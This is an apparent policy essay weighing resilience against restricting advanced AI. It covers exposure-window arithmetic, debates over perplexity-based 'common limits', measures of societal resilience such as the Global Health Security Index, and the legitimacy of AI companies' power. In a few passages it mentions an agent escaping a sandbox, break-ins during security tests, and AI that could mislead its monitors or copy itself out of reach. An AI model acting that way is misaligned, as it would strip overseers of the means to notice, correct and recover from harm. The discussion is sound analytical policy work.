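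History gives Kapoor and Narayanan's view some support. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Cybersecurity is a closer precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders got more out of these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

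The precedent is good evidence that free access to a dangerous tool can help defenders more than attackers, at least where defenders can fix the flaws they find. It is weaker evidence for hospitals and water companies that patch slowly, and weaker still for biology, where there is no equivalent of a software update for the whole population.

Resilience also faces a political problem. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government has a poor record on all three. Restricting a few companies is easier. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem and conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if a government won't pay for better defences, it may have to choose between an imperfect restriction and very little protection.

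A government that restricted AI successfully would still need resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures interact in ways nobody foresees. Companies are putting AI agents into such systems. Jackson argues that a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could eventually gain more from it than the first to adopt it. His four scenarios show why every country needs resilience, but they all fall between radical abundance and cataclysm, so they don't show that resilience would be enough in the worst case.

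### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position. She accepts that misuse of advanced AI could be catastrophic, but thinks a strict nonproliferation regime would probably be ineffective and would damage freedom. She proposes adapting during the period between a capability's first appearance at a leading company and its wide availability. On this view, a restriction that only delays the spread of a capability can be worthwhile if people use the delay to adapt.

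Bernardi and co-authors likewise treat adaptation and capability restriction as complements. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of them, adds that it is hard to restrict only the harmful uses of a capability, and that researchers often can't tell in advance whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. The post compares AI with cars, where road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to measures such as seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving. The comparison supports using both approaches, since these measures included changes to the car itself as well as to how people drove.

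An invented example shows how the timing works. Suppose defenders need 14 months to prepare for a new capability, counting from when they first get access to the model. They get access 3 months before the public release, and dangerous use becomes widely possible 8 months after it. Society is then exposed for:

14 − 3 − 8 = 3 months

Paying for security staff at small utilities shortens the 14 months, and giving defenders access sooner lengthens the 3 months. Better model safeguards, tighter security against theft and limits on open-weight release can lengthen the 8 months. The table compares these policies with two cases of faster AI progress.

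| Case | Defence time (months) | Early access (months) | Spread after release (months) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Utilities install fixes faster | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Defenders get access sooner | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Restrictions slow the spread | 14 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Faster AI progress halves the time to spread | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, but AI also speeds up part of the defence | 11.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

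In the last row, 5 of the 14 months are spent finding weaknesses and writing fixes, and the other 9 are spent installing them. AI halves the 5 months but doesn't shorten the 9. Exposure rises from 3 months to 4.5 even though AI has helped the defenders.

Postponing the public release by three months may not remove three months of exposure. If attackers have to wait for others to copy the released model, they also get the capability three months later, and the exposure disappears. But if a rival is going to publish an equally capable open-weight model on a fixed date, attackers get the capability then, whatever the first company does. Society is still exposed for three months, and the public waits longer for the benefits.

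Faster progress also brings new dangers more often. If a new dangerous capability appears every 12 months and causes 3 months of exposure, society is exposed a quarter of the time, but this rises to three-quarters if one appears every 6 months and causes 4.5 months of exposure. Even that assumes overworked security teams can prepare for the next danger while still dealing with the last. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years measured as over the previous two. This suggests that new dangers will arrive sooner, but it doesn't show that they will spread faster after release, because the index tracks the best model rather than the models attackers can get.

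Counting months of exposure is most useful when harm builds up gradually. If AI-assisted fraud costs a country $50 million a month, three months of exposure cost $150 million, and each month avoided saves $50 million. If each month instead carries a 1% chance of a man-made pandemic, the chance over three months is about 3%, which many people would consider intolerable even though the exposure is just as short.

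### The case for restricting AI itself

The argument from irreversible harm starts with Wildavsky's exception. A company that delays a safe model by six months loses revenue, and its customers lose six months of use. If it releases the weights of a dangerous model, it can't take them back. When nobody knows which kind of model the company has, the possibility of permanent harm is a reason to wait. But the same model might find a treatment for a disease or help hospitals repair their software, and waiting would delay those benefits. The argument is therefore much stronger when the company has specific evidence of danger than when it just can't prove that the model is safe.

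A second argument for restricting AI applies where attackers can move faster than defenders. In biology, an attacker might need to succeed only once, while health officials have to detect the outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment and distribute it while the disease spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills, and that each of these gives society a chance to intervene. This reply is weaker if AI can also teach the practical skills.

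Resilience may not be enough against loss of control, because it depends on people being able to notice and repair harm. A hospital can recover from a ransomware attack if the attackers don't control its backups. An AI system that could mislead the people monitoring it, or copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach, might take away the means of recovery. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that advanced AI may not be controllable and could pose global risks. It also says that earlier arms-control regimes are a poor model because AI has many uses and many private developers, and its risks come from how its capabilities interact with institutions and infrastructure, not from a single kind of weapon.

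How urgent this is depends on how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argued, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn their assumptions about its limits. The group sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. If the group is right, 14 months of preparation could be far too long, because defenders would be preparing for models that were already obsolete.

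Rejecting the "normal technology" view doesn't necessarily mean favouring restriction. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their picture of AI is deeply wrong but that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down would hold back a country's defences while its adversaries kept improving their attacks. This is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against a limit that its rivals also observe.

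### How the positions fare against the evidence of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the best models by a few months at most, and that open-weight models are only months behind. These broad estimates don't measure how soon an attacker could do something dangerous. A model available through a company's website may still refuse harmful requests, and an open-weight model that matches the best models at programming may be further behind in virology.

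If the estimate is roughly right, a permanent nonproliferation regime looks unrealistic, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. But a short gap also leaves less time to adapt. In the invented example, shortening the gap from 8 months to 4 raises the exposure from 3 months to 7. A short gap can therefore also be a reason to slow the most advanced models themselves, because limiting who gets them after release adds so little time.

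In cybersecurity, defenders are trying to use this gap. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) described an urgent effort to disclose and fix critical flaws that leading AI systems had found in the core infrastructure of the internet. Some people were calling the disclosures "Black October". Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects other capabilities to set off similar, overlapping races. The disclosures are good evidence that advanced AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, though finding them sooner doesn't solve slow patching.

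The best direct test in biology showed less danger than many people feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that written advice can't easily replace practical skill. The trial is also much better evidence than a written exam for the model, because people had to do the laboratory work themselves.

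But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and with 153 participants it could have missed a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about people with scientific training, who might need help with only one or two difficult steps. The result was a good reason not to panic about the models of 2025, but researchers would need to repeat the trial regularly for it to guide decisions about new releases.

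The most direct evidence on restriction comes from the AI companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" for their models. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70,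 but said he didn't know what they would be. He treats surprise as a reason to stop and improve monitoring first, whereas Wildavsky had treated it as a reason to rely on resilience.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

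On the same day, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

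Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same, and it would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

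Comparing companies is difficult too. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 84. The one that divides it into 120 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while the one that uses 150 averages 0.56 and appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Testing both on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this particular problem.

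It would be harder to stop companies from gaming the perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would look weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text less well. They still think the limit would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a wider set of limits.

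This exchange weakens the claim that restriction is impractical, because two leading developers have now published sensitive figures and described real delays. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from outside systems. But these delays are short and self-imposed, and both companies would benefit if a shared limit held back their competitors. Nobody has yet shown that such a limit would last if a rival chose to ignore it.

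### Which approach suits which danger

Societies can rely mainly on resilience against fraud, phishing and most ordinary hacking, because victims can usually recover, defenders can use the same models as attackers, and the capabilities have already spread too far to withdraw. The case for relying on resilience is weaker where the organisations at risk can't afford to defend themselves and nobody else will pay.

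Toner's approach works best when a defence exists but takes longer to install than the capability takes to spread. A water company that needs nine months to install a patch could benefit from a temporary limit on a powerful hacking model. The limit should come with money to install the patch and a date for reviewing progress, because otherwise the company may be no safer when the limit ends.

Restricting AI itself makes most sense when a single failure could be permanent, defences outside the AI system are unlikely to work, and so few developers have the capability that one rule could bind them all. Loss of control over a new frontier model could meet all these conditions, but perhaps only for the few months before other developers catch up. Engineered pathogens are a harder case because an outbreak could kill millions of people before anyone contained it, yet restrictions can't keep the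 relevant models scarce forever. A government that delays the spread of these models would have to use the time to extend DNA screening to every supplier, speed up outbreak detection and stockpile protective equipment.

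## How can a society's resilience to AI be measured?

A government can't tell whether extra time or money has made its country safer unless it can measure resilience. Researchers mainly do this either by recording how far a service's performance falls after a shock and how quickly it recovers, or by scoring a society's preparations before a shock. The first method is more direct, but it can only be used after people have suffered the damage. Scoring preparations gives results in time to act on them, provided the scores cover the preparations that matter.

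### Measuring the loss after a shock

The best-known formula for the loss comes from Michel Bruneau and co-authors, who proposed it in 2003 for earthquakes. Let *Q*(*t*) be the percentage of a service that is working at time *t*. If a shock strikes at *t*₀ and the service has fully recovered by *t*₁, the loss is:

*L* = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a region's card payments to 40% of their normal level, and they recover steadily over 10 days. The shortfall starts at 60 percentage points and shrinks in a straight line to zero, so the integral is the area of a triangle:

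½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days

That is as much lost service as three days with no card payments. The region could halve the loss to 150 by keeping 70% of payments running at the worst moment, or by recovering in 5 days. Doing both would cut the loss to 75.

A 10% shortfall that lasts 30 days gives the same loss of 300. A hospital would much rather run at 90% power for a month than lose all its power for three days, but the formula gives both the same score. A regional average also doesn't show whether everyone lost some of the service or one town lost all of it.

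The formula uses the level before the shock as its target, so it mostly measures what Holling called engineering resilience. A bank that restores the same weak login system within an hour scores very well, even though it is just as easy to attack again. Failed attacks cause no loss, so an analyst who wants to credit prevention must also count how often attacks succeed. If one attack succeeds every five years and each causes a loss of 300 percentage-point-days, the expected loss is 60 percentage-point-days a year.

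Outages suit this method best. Gandhi and colleagues describe how a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications in July 2024, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. AI didn't cause that outage, but the failure of a model that many firms rely on could spread similarly. The dollar cost doesn't show how far each service fell or how long it took to recover. Operators would need hourly records of their service to calculate that. The formula is less useful for fraud, where no service stops, and for growing dependence on AI, which has no obvious *t*₀.

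### Scoring preparedness in advance

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to score countries before a shock. They borrowed a method from disaster planning, in which analysts first decide what makes a society resilient and then choose measurable indicators to stand in for each factor. The framework groups these indicators under its three pillars of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and the table gives some of its indicators.

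| Pillar | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people online; share of businesses that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; stocks of medicine |
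| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure; AI literacy | Screening of DNA orders; sharing of information about threats; protection of the health system |

Some vulnerability indicators, such as national income and tax revenue as a share of the economy, apply to both kinds of attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but thought researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess how well a society could deal with it.

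The scores could come from questionnaires that local officials or outside experts fill in, from statistics, or from both. Officials know their own systems best but have a reason to make them look good. Statistics are harder to inflate but may measure the wrong thing. For example, the prototype's suggested stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals is the number of developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. But a country with many app developers may still have nobody who can defend its water company from cyberattacks.

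The pillars also overlap. Hospital beds count under vulnerability, but a hospital with spare beds can also cope better with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two pillars cleanly. They rejected this definition because that harm would be hard to measure.

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Much of the health data came from the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores countries on their preparedness for outbreaks. Several results show that a high rank can be misleading. Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of dangerous research, but it scored only 50% and didn't require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. A United Nations agency put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government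 bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

Other results were hard to interpret. About 30.5% of Australian businesses with at least 10 employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of 19.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks, or they may be better at noticing them. For another entry, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compared Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents with a NATO standard and gave it a B−. Another evaluator could not easily check that grade without knowing what instructions Claude had received.

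Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia a total score because they had neither an ideal level of resilience nor the same data for other countries to compare it with. Many of their sources were rankings, which show whether Australia is ahead of other countries but not whether it is safe. They often struggled to find recent data and found no cybersecurity index that published its detailed scores in a useful form.

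The trial was still useful because it identified four areas where Australia might improve: medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, security practices across government, and the cyber workforce. A minister who learns that 85% of government bodies miss a security requirement can act on that without knowing the country's overall score.

### How averaging can decide a ranking

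Someone will eventually want a single number, if only to compare countries. The method used to combine the pillars can determine which country ranks first. Suppose two countries have scores from 0 to 1 on each pillar, with vulnerability reversed so that a higher score is always better.

| | Vulnerability (reversed) | Coping | Adaptive | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
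| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, so A's strong pillars make up for its weak one and A scores higher. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root. A's product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, and the cube root of that is about 0.55, so B scores higher.

The right method depends on whether one capacity can replace another. The arithmetic mean is reasonable if good emergency services can fully compensate for poor long-term planning, while the geometric mean is more accurate if each capacity is of little use without the others. Analysts rarely know which is the case for AI. The result is also sensitive to small errors, because A would match B on the geometric mean if its adaptive score rose from 0.2 to 0.27. It also depends on the weights, since B scores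 higher on a weighted arithmetic mean if adaptive capacity gets more than about 43% of the total weight.

Researchers have had this problem with the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which uses arithmetic means. Chang and McAleer (2020), in *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, recalculated it with geometric and harmonic means. They found that two of its six categories, "rapid response" and "detection and reporting", had the largest impact. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* calls the index's weights arbitrary and points out that some indicators can only score 0 or 100 while others use the whole range.

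### Did the Global Health Security Index predict anything?

COVID-19 tested the GHS Index harder than most preparedness indexes have been tested. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published scores for 195 countries in late 2019, just before the pandemic. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0 and tied for 35th.

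In one of the first comparisons, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 rich countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to mid-May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. Countries with a better rank on the index tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1.

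This was weak evidence against the index. It covered only the first few months, when some countries had not yet reached their first peak, and the data was poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which would mean that more people had recovered than had caught the disease. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the relationship between scores and death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom changed greatly over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was +0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

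Prepared countries also count their dead more thoroughly. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this when comparing deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case. Before any correction, a preparedness score 10% higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths per person. It was associated with 7% fewer deaths after adjusting for missing deaths, and 10% fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

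Age matters because COVID-19 mainly killed older people, and countries that score high on the Global Health Security index tend to have more of them. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The index did not significantly predict deaths in the same analysis. It was also of little use in predicting how soon a country would find its first case, which depended mostly on how many travellers arrived from China.

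Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. Some of them had helped to make the index. They started with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

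ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American death rate at age *i* × number of people aged *i*)

In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 10 million people, but one has an older population. If people of each age died at American rates, the older country would have 30,000 deaths and the younger one 10,000. The older country actually has 24,000, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8, while the younger one has 15,000, a ratio of 1.5. The older country has more deaths per person but does better once age is taken into account.

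Before this adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, and the link remained when Ledesma and colleagues controlled for national income. But the link disappeared when they replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. In countries with poor death records, any estimate of excess deaths relies heavily on a statistical model, so the evidence for the index depends partly on which model is right.

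*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 measures of preparedness, including the GHS Index, in 177 countries. After adjusting for age, income, climate and other conditions, it found that none of the measures had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates.

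Income may explain some of the disagreement. Rich countries have better hospitals, better records and higher scores, so an index can appear to predict deaths when it mostly identifies rich countries. Dieleman, Hulland, Bollyky and others argued in 2024 that tests of preparedness measures must properly account for this. Jang, Choi and colleagues (*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2026) divided 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within each group the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, but the result suggests that the index distinguishes rich countries from poorer ones better than it compares similar countries.

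Geography also affects how well an index predicts outcomes. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed islands separately because many of them could keep the virus out by closing their borders. Among the other countries, a higher score predicted fewer deaths even after they controlled for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher would correspond to about 27 fewer. Scores did not predict deaths among islands, where excess mortality averaged 59 per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere. The index largely failed to capture islands' ability to close their borders, which was their most effective defence.

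*The U.S. and COVID-19* (GHS Index, 2020) defended the index by pointing out that its main finding was that no country was fully prepared, so coming first did not make the United States ready. In a later statement, the GHS Index team added that the United States had the lowest possible score on public confidence in government when the pandemic began. That is fair, but few people who saw only the headline score could have known it. Averaging the six category scores differently would not have helped much either, because the weakness was hidden inside one category. The American category scores in 2019 ranged from 73.8 to 98.2, and their geometric mean is 82.7, barely below their arithmetic mean of 83.1.

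*Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* offers a more general defence: these measures are meant to find gaps that countries should fill. They don't capture whether political leaders will use what a country has. On this view, the index is a checklist, and people were wrong to treat it as a forecast. But the checklist has little value if filling the gaps doesn't reduce deaths, so its makers still need evidence that it does. The best evidence is for the category that covers government effectiveness, social conditions and infrastructure, which was the only one that Ledesma and colleagues could link to fewer deaths with all three sets of mortality estimates.

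Nobody should expect an AI index to do better without a similar test. A global software outage would be a reasonable test because the same fault reaches many countries at once. Researchers could publish countries' preparedness scores beforehand and state which outcome they will compare them with, such as how long hospitals take to restore their systems. They would then need to adjust for each country's income and reliance on the failed software.

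### Exercises, stress tests and incident data

An exercise can produce a loss curve without a disaster. Suppose a water company switches off its control AI on a quiet night, service falls to 80% of normal, and staff restore it steadily over four hours. The loss is ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 percentage-point-hours. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether training had helped, and running it at several companies would let a regulator compare them.

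The number of exercises a country holds is less informative. The GHS Index has an indicator for whether countries practise their response plans, and Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant link between that indicator and COVID-19 deaths. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, so it doesn't show that exercises don't help. But researchers who rely on public information can learn that an exercise took place much more easily than they can learn how badly it went. Exercises can also be too easy, because staff who know the date will prepare and managers may choose a scenario they can already handle. An outside body should therefore write the scenario and keep the date secret where that is safe.

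A stress test can examine on paper dangers that are too large or expensive to stage. Financial regulators, for example, assume a deep recession and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. An AI version could assume that the largest model provider goes offline for three days. Each hospital, bank and utility would list what would stop working and which backup it would use. If most of them named the same backup provider, the regulator would have found a weakness that didn't appear in any one organisation's plan. The UK AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team already includes stress tests in its work. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, especially those about how failures spread from one organisation to another.

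Real incidents test those assumptions, but many governments may not be collecting the data. Gandhi and colleagues could find no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government. Comparing raw counts would also repeat the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies. If one country detects 60% of its incidents and records 300, it had 500. If another detects 10% and records 100, it had 1,000. The second country would look three times safer despite having twice as many incidents. The public knows about the 2026 break-ins during security tests because the AI companies disclosed them. A company that never checked its logs would have fewer incidents on record. Auditors could estimate how much goes unreported by searching the logs of a random sample of organisations. They would also need to know how much each country uses AI, because countries that use it heavily will have more incidents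 even if they are careful.

Response times are often more useful than counts, because they show how well people dealt with the incidents they found. SecureBio's three-day target for outbreak detection is one such measure. Patching times are another, but an average can mislead. Suppose 90 utilities install an urgent patch in 10 days and 10 take 270 days. The median is 10 days and the mean is 36, but attackers have months to exploit the slowest 10. A regulator can judge the danger better from the share of utilities still unpatched after 30 days, which is 10% here.

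Response times are least useful for measuring resilience to the worst dangers. If a service never recovers, Bruneau's formula has no *t*₁ and the loss keeps growing. A country also can't wait for several engineered pandemics to learn how well it would handle one. For these dangers, evaluators can test only parts of the response, such as whether a laboratory detects a harmless test sample in time, or whether staff can shut down an AI agent that ignores their instructions. Even if every part passes its test, the parts may not work together in a real emergency.

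## Who has the right to decide how advanced AI is used?

A society can prepare for harm from AI without settling who has the right to expose it to that harm. A few companies decide how capable their models become, when to release them and what they will refuse to do. These decisions affect people who never agreed to them, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack. Governments could supervise the companies, but they usually know much less about the models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the EU's regulator can't judge whether a company is meeting its obligations without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them. The regulator has to get most of that information from the company.

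Public approval wouldn't show that anyone has the right to decide how advanced AI is used. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that people obey more readily when they think the authorities are legitimate, and that fair treatment does much to persuade them of this. But believing that an authority is legitimate doesn't make it so, and a company could listen courteously to its critics and then ignore them. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a paper on automated decisions, criticises theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with merits such as accuracy and efficiency.

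The political theorist David Beetham set a more demanding test in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). Power must follow established rules, the rules must be justified by beliefs that the powerful and the people under them share, and those people must show consent through their actions. An AI company usually meets the first condition, because releasing a model is legal. Its customers arguably show consent by signing up, but the patient has done nothing to show consent.

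In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that a company's power over people needs justifying even when the company uses it well. A company has this power if it can affect people's interests, change their options or shape their beliefs. When a model refuses a request, it removes an option, so Lazar thinks developers partly govern users through their models. Small effects can also add up. A chatbot that moved each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent could decide a close election. Being subject to someone else's choices undermines a person's freedom and equality, and a community's ability to govern itself. Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar argues that they can't fully answer them unless the right people also hold the power and use it through fair procedures.

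### Ownership and consumer choice

One view is that a model's owners have the right to decide how it is used. A company builds a model with its own and its investors' money, and customers who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. OpenAI makes part of this case in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Customers' freedom to leave an AI company doesn't protect other people from the risks its products create. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose money to a criminal using a cloned voice. Ownership doesn't normally include a right to endanger the neighbours, which is why a farmer may need permission to build a dam on his own land. When the customer is a public service, the people it serves can't switch to a different provider. Claimants have to live with whatever model a welfare office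 buys because, as Parker (2025) observes in *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector*, nobody can shop around for another justice system or welfare state.

Defenders of ownership can reply that courts already protect outsiders by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This works fairly well when the harm is modest and traceable, but victims may be unable to trace AI's part in an attack, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Ownership and choice therefore justify many ordinary decisions, such as a chatbot's price and tone, but not decisions about how much danger everyone else should bear.

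### Expertise and good results

Developers understand their models better than anyone else, which might give them a claim to set the rules. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a careful version of this argument from expertise. He held, roughly, that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a patient who wants to recover does better to take the dose the pharmacist recommends than to choose one alone.

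Lazar's example of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows where the argument fails. Phone apps that warned people about infected contacts worked properly only with a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but couldn't support the work of human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but they were experts in Bluetooth, not in how much privacy a country should give up for public health. Lazar thinks the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

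Expertise gives some authority. A company that sees its AI agent breaking out of a test should shut it down without waiting for a vote, and an incompetent regulator has a weak claim to obedience however it gained power. These cases support expert authority over technical questions and emergencies, but not letting a company decide which results count as good and then judge its own performance by them.

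### Democratic law

The case for law starts from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes how large groups face problems that need a coordinated response, but their members disagree about what those problems are and how to solve them. Some anarchist philosophers deny that this gives anyone a right to rule. Supporters of democracy answer that an elected legislature at least gives each citizen an equal say in who makes the rules and lets the losing side try again.

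*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, rates governance arrangements on their legitimacy. An arrangement is "strong" if a legislature authorised it after public deliberation and officials give public reasons for their decisions. It is "failing" if private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Much of the dispute about AI companies is over whether their power is quasi-governmental. A company hardly exercises such power by choosing a chatbot's tone, but it comes much closer when it decides which medical or political questions the chatbot will answer for hundreds of millions of people.

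Elected governments can also abuse their power or lack the knowledge to use it well. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had never publicly given an American company, and Anthropic sued. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company. But he argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI helps choose bombing targets, and that the decision shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral courage.

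The dispute is a better argument for legislation than for obeying the department. A demand from one part of the executive carries much less democratic authority than a law that elected representatives have debated and passed, even though voters chose the president. The lack of knowledge is easier to fix, since a legislature can set up an expert agency with the power to demand information, though it has to pay for the experts.

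### Participation by the people affected

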